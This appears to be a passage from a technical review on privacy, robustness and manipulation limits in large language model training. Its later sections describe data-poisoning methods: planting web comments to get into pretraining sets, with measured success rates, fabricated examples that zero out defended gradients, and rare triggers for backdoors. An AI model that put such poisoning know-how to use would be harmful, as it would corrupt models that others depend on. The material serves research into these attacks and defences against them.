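The error must also be small compared with the honest average, which can be much shorter than Δ. For a private average, the condition for a useful estimate is therefore

σ√d ≪ N × (length of the honest average / Δ).

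If the true average gradient has one thousandth of the maximum length, then with a trillion parameters and a billion people, the noise is as large as the signal even before σ increases it. Training also needs thousands of such averages, all drawing on the same privacy budget. Keeping √d far below N is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

### When most directions do not matter

The general version of Kattis and Nikolov's theorem depends on the shape of the set K that contains every possible vector, not on d alone. It replaces Δ√d with the Gaussian mean width of K, which is the largest value of x · g for any x in K, averaged over random Gaussian vectors g. For a ball of radius Δ, this width is about Δ√d. If all the vectors lie in a flat slice with only k dimensions, it is about Δ√k, however many parameters the model has.

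When people complete a sentence about tennis with one name each, every vector has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. With a trillion possible completions, the Gaussian mean width would be about 7.5, compared with a million for a ball of radius 1. Kattis and Nikolov describe a method that uses this smaller width by adding noise to the average and then moving the result to the nearest point of K.

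*When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) extends the idea from averages to training. It defines G_k as a limit on the length of the gradient left after removing the best-chosen k directions. For convex error functions, the paper bounds the extra error of standard private training in terms of how fast G_k falls as k grows. If G_k is almost zero at k = 1,000, the extra error should be closer to that of a model with a thousand parameters than to that of one with a trillion. The method still adds noise to every parameter, but the error function is nearly flat in the remaining directions, so noise there adds little error.

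This shows that a private version of a model need not be inaccurate just because the model has many parameters. It doesn't settle the matter for language models, because pretraining a deep network is not a convex problem and whether G_k declines fast has to be checked in each case. If rare facts each have their own direction in parameter space, the decline may be slow for those facts, which are the subject of Feldman's argument.

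### Models trained privately from scratch

Evidence about pretraining has to come from training runs. The standard method for private training, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length, averages the clipped gradients over a batch, adds Gaussian noise to every entry, and uses the result to update the model. The total noise is the same for any batch size, so a larger batch leaves less noise in the average.

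*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) measures how this affects the best use of a given budget. McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with up to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. From the results they estimated the lowest achievable error for any combination of computation, privacy and number of people, where each person contributes one sequence of 512 tokens. They used the noise level to calculate the effect of the very large batches that private training needs, instead of running those batches.

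With 10²² arithmetic operations for training, the optimal private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Private models also needed far more text per parameter, between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens for ε between 1 and 10, compared with the usual recommendation of 20. Extra computation eventually stopped reducing the error. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, this happened at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues suggest using data from a billion people and a "generous" ε of about 10 to train a billion-parameter model optimally.

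In both examples the best model has about as many parameters as there are people. This is consistent with the original requirement about d and N, but two examples with different values of ε do not establish a rule. They also concern the size at which adding parameters stops being worthwhile, whereas the argument of El-Mhamdi and colleagues requires a size beyond which accuracy is impossible. The scaling laws do confirm the practical part of their warning, that at a fixed level of privacy and with a fixed number of contributors, a race to build larger models does not produce better ones.

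Google used a refined version of these scaling laws to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for every sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, so d was well below N, counting sequences instead of people. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences, for a total of about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. Based on the reported noise setting, the noise in each entry of the average gradient was about 1.2 millionths of the clipping length. Over a billion entries, this gives a noise vector about 4% as long as the clipping length.

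The scores below are percentages of correct answers on four standard tests. Gemma 3 1B is Google's non-private model of the same size, and GPT-2 is an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
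| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that it is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The gap is widest on TriviaQA, where the non-private model gives three and a half times as many correct answers. Feldman's argument would predict this, since trivia questions often depend on facts that few documents mention. Some of the gap may have causes other than privacy, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe.

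In return, the privacy protection appears to work. Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, whereas every non-private Gemma model produced some.

VaultGemma shows that private pretraining can produce a working language model, but it performs only at the level of GPT-2. It is therefore not a counterexample to the strong reading, which denies only that a model can be both safe and *highly accurate*. It fits the middle reading much better. A year later, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) still chose VaultGemma as the privately pretrained model to study in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They also found that when models wrote encyclopaedia articles, VaultGemma's contained a smaller share of supported claims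 than the non-private Gemma models' did.

They saw the same effect, in a weaker form, when privacy applied only to fine-tuning, the additional training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its pretraining data. For 124 articles on artificial intelligence, many about products that GPT-J could not have known, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Without any fine-tuning, 32.9% were correct, so at ε = 8 the model had learned nothing measurable about these subjects. Privacy reduced accuracy less for science articles, whose subjects the pretraining data probably covered.

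The private models made false statements about what they had failed to learn, rather than leaving it out. A private model learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the data. The private models still often predicted the text of the science articles better than the ordinary model did, so the usual measure of a language model's quality can hide this kind of damage.

### Why a measured gap is not a minimum

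A theorem can establish a loss of accuracy that no private method can avoid, whereas an experiment measures the loss from one method, which a better method may reduce. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes one such improvement. It takes a model of 355 million parameters, pretrains it on public text, and then fine-tunes part of it on the emails of Enron employees, with a privacy guarantee for each user. Its new step is to use some of the privacy budget to choose public pretraining sources that suit the private emails. At ε = 1, this reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by roughly 13% compared with an equal mixture of 16 public sources, without weakening the guarantee.

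The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may shrink in the same way, and Google's researchers expect it to. Lower bounds would show how far it can shrink, but the known ones depend on quantities that nobody has yet determined for language: the length of the true average gradient, the effective dimension and the share of facts that appear only once. The middle reading therefore correctly describes private pretraining as of 2025, but nobody has proved that it must remain true.

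### What the guarantee leaves exposed

El-Mhamdi and colleagues anticipated that developers would point to successful private models, and they raise several objections to those models' guarantees. One is that protecting each piece of text may not protect a person. If someone repeats a secret in five emails, and each email has its own guarantee with ε = 3, the simplest calculation multiplies five factors of e³ to get e¹⁵, or more than three million. A bound that loose excludes practically nothing. More careful calculations give a smaller factor, but it also grows quickly with repetition.

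This applies to VaultGemma, whose training data include some documents up to seven times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate item, so for seven copies of one sequence the simple calculation gives a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. A single use of ε = 14 gives the same factor, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite that setting, used in Apple's iOS 10, as unreasonably large. A person who writes 300 words a day fills more than a thousand sequences in ten years. These factors describe only what the guarantee rules out, and the actual leak may be far smaller.

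Sinha and McKenna acknowledge the limitation, writing that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. They would prefer guarantees for whole users wherever the data show who wrote what, but web text often doesn't. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, adds that it is hard to calculate how much privacy remains when users contribute many texts or when texts depend on one another. Guarantees for users also reduce accuracy more than guarantees for sequences, because there are fewer users than sequences and each user's combined influence on the model is larger.

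Another objection concerns claims that large language models can learn privately with little loss of accuracy. These claims usually refer to fine-tuning, as in the Enron experiment, where the privacy guarantee covers the emails but leaves the pretraining data exposed. Sinha and colleagues agree, and warn that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security. Good results from private fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence against the impossibility argument, because much of the accuracy comes from text that has no protection.

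The last and most fundamental objection is that a person's secrets often appear in other people's data. Parents discuss a child's illness by email, a careless employee leaks a company's plans, and relatives share genes. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's data will hardly change the model. If ten of Anna's friends have written about her illness, the model can learn of it without Anna's own emails, so it can reveal the illness without violating the guarantee.

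A stricter definition could require that no group of, say, twenty people has much influence on the model. But the model would then be unable to learn most things that only twenty people have written about, whether rumours about Anna or the properties of a rare mineral. Because the number of contributors doesn't distinguish sensitive information from the rest, a developer would need to recognise it some other way, such as by its content or source. This difficulty strengthens the case for a conflict between privacy and accuracy, although El-Mhamdi and colleagues don't offer a theorem for the stricter requirement, and the Kattis and Nikolov bound covers only the ordinary one.

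### How much models leak without a guarantee

Almost no language model has a formal privacy guarantee, so the practical alternative to differential privacy is to measure how much a model reveals. Morris and colleagues' test for whether a passage was in the training data is a membership inference attack. They extrapolate that it would hardly beat guessing on an average passage in a current model. The usual score for such attacks, AUC, is the probability that the attack ranks a random training passage above a random passage from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

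*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tests an attack called LiRA, which requires much more computation. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the passage and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles more. Hayes and colleagues applied LiRA to models with the GPT-2 architecture and 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack succeeded, but its score stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

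A guarantee with ε = 2 and a negligible δ limits every attack to a score of e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88. The unprotected models leaked less in these tests than VaultGemma's guarantee would permit for a sequence, but that does not make them more private, because the guarantee covers every sequence and every possible attack. The measured score is an average over passages for one attack, and a better attack could raise it. An average can also hide severe leaks. If a model fully leaked one training passage in ten and leaked nothing about the others, the score would be only 0.55.

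Scale seems to protect single passages. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the weak results of these attacks on language models to larger training sets and fewer passes over the data, which leave less trace of each item. It adds that recent attacks overcome this by combining the evidence from many passages. Suppose an attack rates training passages, on average, only a tenth of a standard deviation higher than other passages. Its score is 0.53 for a single passage. For an author with 1,000 passages that are either all in the training data or all absent from it, the average rating gives a score of about 0.99, provided the passages behave independently. It may therefore be easy to detect that a prolific writer's work was used in training, even if the model reveals almost nothing about any single passage.

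## Whether differences between contributors leave room for manipulation

Apart from privacy, the security argument concerns what dishonest contributors can do to the model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say the bottleneck here is heterogeneity, meaning systematic differences between the data of different honest contributors. For example, people disagree about who is the greatest tennis player of all time, and collecting more text from the same people would not make their answers converge.

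Contributors also differ because each of them supplies little text. Suppose every item a person writes yields a gradient with independent noise of size σ in each of its d entries. After m items, the person's average gradient is typically about σ√(d/m) away from what unlimited text would give. With σ = 1, a trillion parameters and a million items, that distance is 1,000. Four times as much text would halve it, but would not reduce differences that come from actual disagreement, such as disagreement about tennis players.

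When all honest contributors write alike and supply plenty of text, their gradients are nearly identical, so an honest majority is enough to expose anyone who sends a different one. When honest contributors write differently, a dishonest one can pass for an unusual honest one. Language users differ enough that readers can often guess who wrote a message from its style alone. Fake accounts are also plentiful. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that Facebook removed 6 billion in 2019.

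### Two explanations of the same data

The theorem on manipulation has a short proof. N contributors each submit a vector of length at most Δ, and f of them are dishonest. The method receives all N vectors, with no indication of which are honest, and has to estimate the average of the honest ones. Suppose N − f of the vectors are at −Δ on a line and the other f are at +Δ.

One possibility is that the f contributors at +Δ are the dishonest ones, which makes the honest average −Δ. But they may instead be a genuine minority, while f of the contributors at −Δ are dishonest and have copied the majority. The honest group then consists of f vectors at +Δ and N − 2f at −Δ, and its average is −Δ + 2fΔ/(N − f). The data are identical in both cases, so the method has no basis for answering differently. The two averages are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, so every estimate misses at least one of them by at least

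fΔ/(N − f).

For example, suppose two of ten contributors are dishonest and Δ = 1. Eight submit −1 and two submit 1. The honest average is −1 if the two who submitted 1 are dishonest, and −0.5 if they are honest and two of the others are dishonest. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is −0.75, which is off by 0.25 in either case.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a model of 10¹² parameters and one malicious contributor in a thousand. They take Δ to be about √d, or a million, and find that no method can guarantee a squared error below about 10⁶. (The bound as printed has an extra factor of ½, which a footnote removes.) A squared error of 10⁶ is a distance of 1,000, or one thousandth of Δ. That fraction comes from f/(N − f) = 1/999, and it would be the same for a model with a single parameter because the whole proof takes place on a line.

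If every vector has length at most Δ, f dishonest contributors can move the plain average at most 2fΔ/N away from the honest average. The theorem's minimum is about half of that, so even the best possible defence can do little more than halve the worst-case error of a plain average with a length limit. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how little a clever averaging rule can add than of how much damage an attacker can do.

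The worst-case figure of 10⁶ also requires that honest contributors be able to disagree as strongly as the length limit allows. If the two groups are a distance D apart instead of 2Δ, the same argument gives a minimum error of fD/(2(N − f)), which goes to zero as D does. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not measure how far apart the gradients of real language users are. An error of one thousandth of Δ could still ruin a training step in which the honest gradients nearly cancel, so the theorem supports the weak reading of the impossibility claim but does not settle the middle reading.

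### The probability of one next word

The same reasoning applies to much simpler quantities than gradients, such as the probability that a model assigns to a given word after a given context. As in the tennis example, each contributor counts as 1 if they write the word and 0 otherwise. Two contributors can therefore differ by at most 1, so the minimum error is f/(2(N − f)) as long as the fakes are in the minority. In the table, all ten fake accounts write the planted word and no genuine contributor does.

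| Genuine contributors | Fake contributors | Probability of planted word under a plain average | Minimum worst-case error of any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 1% | 0.5 points |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 5.6 points |
| 3 | 10 | 77% | 50 points |
| 0 | 10 | 100% | no honest average to estimate |

The influence of fake contributors depends on their share of the people who write in a particular context, so ten fake accounts can dominate a rare context even if a billion people contribute to the training data. In a common context, a small share of fakes changes the probability by a similarly small amount. With three genuine contributors and ten fakes, any three of the thirteen might be the genuine ones, so the probability based on the genuine contributors alone could be 0 or 1, and no method can do better than predicting one half. If only fabricated documents contain the context, they determine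 the prediction completely, which is why an attacker who plants a backdoor picks a rare trigger.

In a real model, training text from one context can affect estimates for others. Genuine text about tennis may reduce the effect of a planted claim in an unusual sentence about tennis, and planted text may also affect estimates for similar sentences. The table leaves out both effects.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, prove a more general result for almost this problem. Their example is millions of people typing on phones, from whom a developer wants to learn which words follow a given sequence. Each person supplies k samples, and a fraction ε of them are malicious. The honest ones each have their own word probabilities, which differ from a common target by at most η for any set of words. Even with unlimited contributors, no method can reliably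 bring the sum of its errors over all words below

2η + ε/√(2k).

When there are only two possible words, the error in each word's probability is half this sum. If 1% of people are malicious and the honest ones all share the same probabilities, the minimum is 0.35 percentage points when each person supplies one word and 0.05 points when each supplies fifty.

Extra text helps by making fake accounts easier to recognise. If everyone wrote "Federer" two times in five, an account that wrote it fifty times out of fifty would stand out. But if people have firm favourites, a genuine fan also writes it fifty times out of fifty, so the pattern no longer distinguishes a fake account from a genuine one.

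The term 2η, by contrast, stays the same however much each person writes, and it remains even as the share of malicious people approaches zero. It is there because Qiao and Valiant want to recover a target from which all honest people might deviate in the same direction. If the goal is instead the average of what honest people write, this term does not apply, so it is not evidence about manipulation.

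### Measuring disagreement in training

Theorems about training need a measure of how much honest gradients differ, and whether the resulting bounds are meaningful depends on the measure chosen. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) call the established lower bounds for heterogeneous data "essentially vacuous", or too weak to be informative, and report that these bounds differ greatly from experimental results. Three of the five researchers also co-wrote *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*.

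Earlier work assumed that the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean never exceeds a fixed number G², whatever the model's parameters. This assumption fails even for least-squares regression with one parameter. Suppose two participants fit the line y = θx. One holds the data point x = 1, y = 0, and the other holds x = 0, y = 1. The first participant's gradient is θ and the second's is always 0, so the average squared distance from their mean is θ²/4. This grows without limit as θ increases, so no finite G covers every value of θ, and a theorem that relies on G alone does not apply to this problem.

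Allouah and colleagues use two numbers instead:

average squared distance ≤ G² + B² × (length of the mean honest gradient)².

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best common setting of the parameters, where the mean gradient is zero. B measures how fast disagreement can grow as the parameters move away from that setting. In the example, the mean gradient is θ/2 and its square is θ²/4, so G = 0 and B = 1 fit exactly. G is zero because θ = 0 is best for the first participant and every θ is equally good for the second.

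They then prove two limits for bowl-shaped error functions whose curvature is at least μ. With f dishonest participants out of n, a method can guarantee a finite error only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²),

and the error it guarantees is then at least

(1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G².

The next table gives the threshold for three values of B, along with the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) that multiplies G²/8μ.

| B | Dishonest share must be below | Factor at 0.1% dishonest | Factor at 10% | Factor at 16% |
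|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 4.0 |

The proof again relies on two explanations of the same data. One group of f participants firmly wants the parameters at a point z, a second group of f firmly wants them at 0, and everyone else slightly prefers 0. Either firm group could be dishonest. If the group that wants 0 is dishonest, the best setting for the honest participants is close to z, because the rest hardly care. If the group that wants z is dishonest, the best setting is 0. B limits how much weaker the others' preference can be than that of the firm groups. Once the dishonest share reaches 1/(2 + B²), z can be arbitrarily far from 0, so the error has no upper limit.

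If one contributor in a thousand is malicious, B makes almost no difference and the minimum error is about G²/8,000μ. This minimum does not depend directly on the number of parameters, although G might grow with it. Whether the minimum is serious for a language model depends on G²/μ, which Allouah and colleagues estimate only for small problems. They also show that a robust form of gradient descent achieves an error of the same order as the minimum. For error functions that are not bowl-shaped, such as those of deep networks, the guarantee limits only the length of the final gradient, which may be small even when the model is poor.

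In their first experiment, seven honest and three malicious participants trained a linear model by least squares. Each honest participant held a single data point, different from all the others. The malicious ones tried four known attacks, including one that reverses the gradient and one that copies an honest participant to give that participant's data too much weight. The defence averaged each gradient with its nearest neighbours and then discarded the most extreme values for each parameter. Training still converged, but more slowly. They distrusted the older theory because it could not explain this success, since its assumption does not hold for least squares.

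A second experiment shows that the threshold of one half was too optimistic. Ten honest participants, each holding images of only one digit, trained a classifier of handwritten digits while one to nine malicious participants sent reversed gradients. All four robust methods failed to converge once more than a quarter of the participants were malicious. A threshold of a quarter corresponds to B² = 2. The new theorem would lead one to expect these failures, but they do not prove that every method must fail.

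Even the improved theory gives a useful guarantee only when a small enough share of participants is malicious. In a least-squares test with 20 honest participants, its upper limit on the error had roughly the same shape as the measured error, but when more than a quarter of the participants were malicious, the limit was higher than the error of the untrained model. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to loose constants in the proof. All of these experiments used very small models, so they are better evidence about the quality of the bounds than about the safety of language models.

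Strong disagreement can also make defences counterproductive, because a rule that discards unusual gradients also discards those from honest contributors with unusual data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers attackers who can change only the labels in their data. If honest data differ enough, the plain average achieves the best possible order of error, and leading robust rules do not always beat it. This result does not cover someone who plants web pages, because they choose both the context and the words that follow. It fits better with people paid by a developer to rate answers a model has already written, since they control only the ratings.

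### What accuracy means when honest people disagree

All these theorems measure error as a distance from what the honest contributors jointly want or write. That target is reasonable for predicting text, because a model that gives each tennis player's name the right probability describes the contributors' disagreement without having to resolve it.

The honest average is much more doubtful as a standard for a model's behaviour. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that genuine users also write hate speech and misinformation and neglect important subjects. The researchers call fitting and generalising such data "a disputable political stand". A developer who removes hateful but genuine posts deliberately moves the model away from the honest average. Under the theorem this counts as an error, though many users would call it an improvement. A measured loss of accuracy therefore supports the middle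 reading only if people want the model to have that kind of accuracy.

Disagreement becomes harder to handle when developers train a model to give answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

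e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its original behaviour.

Suppose 80% of raters choose a cheerful answer over a concise one nine times out of ten, and the other 20% choose it one time in ten. In the pooled data, the cheerful answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, so the reward model scores it 1.05 higher. The correct difference would be 2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority. Training can then exaggerate the pooled preference. If the original model is equally likely to give either answer, a penalty of β = 1 makes it give the cheerful one 74% of the time, while β = 0.1 makes the cheerful answer about 35,000 times as likely as the concise one.

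Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this observation into an impossibility result. They compare the model that RLHF produces from pooled ratings with the best model for one group u, judged by that group's own reward. The difference, which they call the alignment gap, is at least a positive constant times

ε(1 − η) / β².

Here η is the group's share of the raters, and ε measures how much further its preferences are from a reference group's than any other group's are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences, which is 0.8 in the example. The pooled figure of 74% differs from the majority's 90% by 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8) and from the minority's 10% by 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), so pooling is least accurate for small groups with distinctive preferences.

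The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, that the Bradley-Terry model holds within each group, and that data are unlimited. Its exact form deserves some caution. Chakraborty and colleagues thank two readers for finding a bug in an earlier proof of the supporting lemma, and their outline derives the gap from the square of the difference in rewards, which suggests the bound should contain ε²(1 − η)². Whatever the exponent, one scoring function cannot equal two different ones, and pooling the ratings yields something in between.

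They also measured how well a single reward model predicts each group's choices. They used GPT-4 in place of human raters, instructing it to follow one of two sets of preferences.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of only 2:1, the reward model is no better than guessing for the minority. The groups also seem to have had much in common, because the two accuracies in the first row add up to 137%. They would add up to 100% if the groups had judged the same pairs and always disagreed.

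### Replies to the single-reward theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a way for a model to serve people who disagree. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts raters into groups by their choices, learns a separate reward for each group, and trains the model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. They tested it on Tulu2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, using 50 prompts and GPT-4 as the judge. When they used a single reward and the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 57.5% and 60%. In this small test with simulated raters, the method helped the minority a great deal without hurting the majority.

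*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) points out that, under this remedy, a small group's separate reward model has little data to learn from. In the paper's repeat of an experiment on film reviews, where the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones, the minority did roughly as well as the majority only once it made up about 20% of the raters. The paper's alternative assumes that all groups judge by the same few underlying traits and differ only in the weight they give each one. It learns the traits from everyone's ratings and only the weights from each group's own, and it raised win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF.

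Putting the worst-off group first is also only one possible rule. *Projection Optimization* (2025) shows that it is the extreme case of a family of ways to combine rewards, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving groups influence in proportion to their size. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does not use groups. It learns a collection of reward functions such that, if 74% of people prefer one answer to another, about 74% of the functions score it higher. The collection matched people's divided preferences more closely than the best possible single deterministic reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys other methods, which infer a personal reward for each user from a handful of choices. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some of the work linking such alternatives to voting theory exists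 only as preprints.

A single reward can't always follow majority rule, because majority preferences can form a cycle that no score can represent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever answer has the highest score, a majority prefers another. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that under general preferences the probability of such a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of raters grows. Raters who largely agree would produce fewer cycles. Even without a cycle, a linear reward model can score an answer above one that most raters prefer, as *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes.

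The more important reply for safety may be that people disagree less about it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* accepts that a single reward may be adequate for goals such as model safety. This is plausible for instructions on building a bomb, but less so for jokes about religion. Chakraborty and colleagues cite research by Aroyo and colleagues, including a dataset of safety judgements on chatbot conversations, as evidence that preferences vary greatly with age, gender and ethnicity. The single-reward theorem therefore matters mainly where people dispute what counts as harm.

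### Minorities and fake accounts

Methods that protect minorities can also help manipulators. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters are fakes who work together. In pooled ratings, they have 5% of the influence. If MaxMin-RLHF sorts them into their own group, their number no longer matters, because the method trains the model for whichever group is worst off. The fakes can choose ratings that make their group the worst off. A method that discards unusual ratings would stop them, but it would also discard the ratings of a genuine minority of 50.

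In the proof of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' theorem, the f contributors at the far end of the line may be either fakes or a real minority. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019), which continues Qiao and Valiant's work, similarly describes robustness as ensuring that no small fraction of groups can bias the estimate too much. This limits the influence of any small fraction, honest or not. Personal reward models avoid part of the problem, since a fake account's ratings mainly shape the answers that account receives, but those ratings can still affect other users through whatever the personal models share.

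A developer can resolve the ambiguity only with information from outside the data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend "proof of personhood", a system that gives each person one verifiable digital identity. One person could then no longer count as a thousand contributors, and f would fall from the number of fake accounts to the number of dishonest people. The theorem would still hold, but with a much smaller minimum error. Such a system would not help against real people who believe and repeat disinformation, because they are honest contributors by the theorem's definition.

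## Whether a few fabricated documents can corrupt a large model

Fabricated documents can influence a model only if they end up in its training data. Developers take most of that data from the web and discard much of it as spam or poor writing, so they may discard the fabricated documents too. Those that remain must then change the model's behaviour even if genuine text outnumbers them a million to one, and the change must last through any later training.

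### How planted text reaches the training data

Comment sections let people add text to websites they don't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for language models, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid spamming real sites, they put their own comments into saved copies of the pages. They then processed the copies with the software behind Dolma 3, an openly published training set. The software kept 71.9% of the comments when it extracted the text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed its filters for format, language and quality. An attempt on a random page therefore succeeds with a probability of

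0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. An attacker who reached every page with comments would affect 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The real success rate may be lower, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser. Graf and colleagues ruled out using online advertisements to insert documents, since Common Crawl saves a page before the advertisements load.

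Graf and colleagues also cite attacks in which someone edits Wikipedia or buys expired web addresses listed in published datasets. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that an attacker could corrupt 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large web dataset of captioned images, for about $60.

Many chatbots search the web while answering, so one that repeats a planted claim may have found it there rather than learned it in training. The survey reports an experiment in which an attack that placed five malicious documents per question in the collection a model consulted succeeded more than 90% of the time. Even with search switched off, a model may repeat a false story because honest people believed it and few reliable pages discuss it. Counting how often chatbots repeat propaganda therefore does not show how much of it came from poisoned training data.

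Graf and colleagues avoided this problem by training models from scratch with and without planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For 20 new statements, the researchers checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the version that favoured the same company. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without planted text, 63.7% when such text made up 0.001% of the training data, and 71.5% at 0.1%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, these figures fell to 51.3%, 53.6% and 54.0%, so most of the effect had disappeared in that model. In the smallest model, about 40% of the effect remained.

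### Hoang's theorem on high dimension

A theorem by Hoang gives a reason to expect models with many parameters to be especially vulnerable. It covers linear regression and logistic regression, a similar method for yes/no labels. The model has D parameters and trains on H honest and P fabricated examples. The developer uses one of two standard defences, either clipping the gradients before averaging them or replacing their average with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Each gradient has the same influence on the geometric median however far away it is, so a few extreme values cannot move it far.

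If

D ≥ 169 × H²/P²,

then for any parameters the attacker wants, there are very probably P fabricated examples that make the defended gradient zero at those parameters. Training that reaches this point will stop there.

The attack works because honest gradients nearly cancel in high dimension. A random vector of length 1 with D entries has a component of only about 1/√D in any chosen direction. In these two kinds of regression, each gradient is parallel to its example's input. If honest inputs point evenly in all directions, only a small part of each gradient points in the direction honest examples share, and the rest averages out. Hoang proves that when every honest gradient has length 1, their expected value has length at most 12/√D. Allowing for chance, the sum of H such gradients has length at most about 13H/√D. Fabricated gradients can all point the same way, so P of them can cancel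 a sum of length up to P. The attack therefore works when 13H/√D ≤ P, which is the condition above in another form.

If there is one fabricated example for every 100 honest ones, the threshold is 169 × 100², or about 1.7 million parameters. At this size √D is 1,300, so the combined length of the honest gradients is at most 13H/1,300 = H/100, which is the most the fabricated gradients can cancel. Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters trained on web-crawled data must count as "highly insecure".

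The theorem also requires at least 1,024 parameters and at least 6,272 × D × ln D honest examples, where D is the number of parameters. For 1.7 million parameters, it requires about 150 billion honest examples and 1.5 billion fabricated ones. Hoang extends the result to smaller datasets if the number of fabricated examples is at least 728 × √(H ln D), where H is the number of honest examples. This minimum grows more slowly than the honest data but is still very large. With a trillion honest examples and a trillion parameters, it is 3.8 billion fabricated examples, or about 0.4% of the honest number.

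Real text probably violates the assumption about directions. Common words and grammatical patterns occur in most documents, and many honest gradients should therefore share large components and reinforce each other. The theorem also does not show that training will reach the attacker's parameters.

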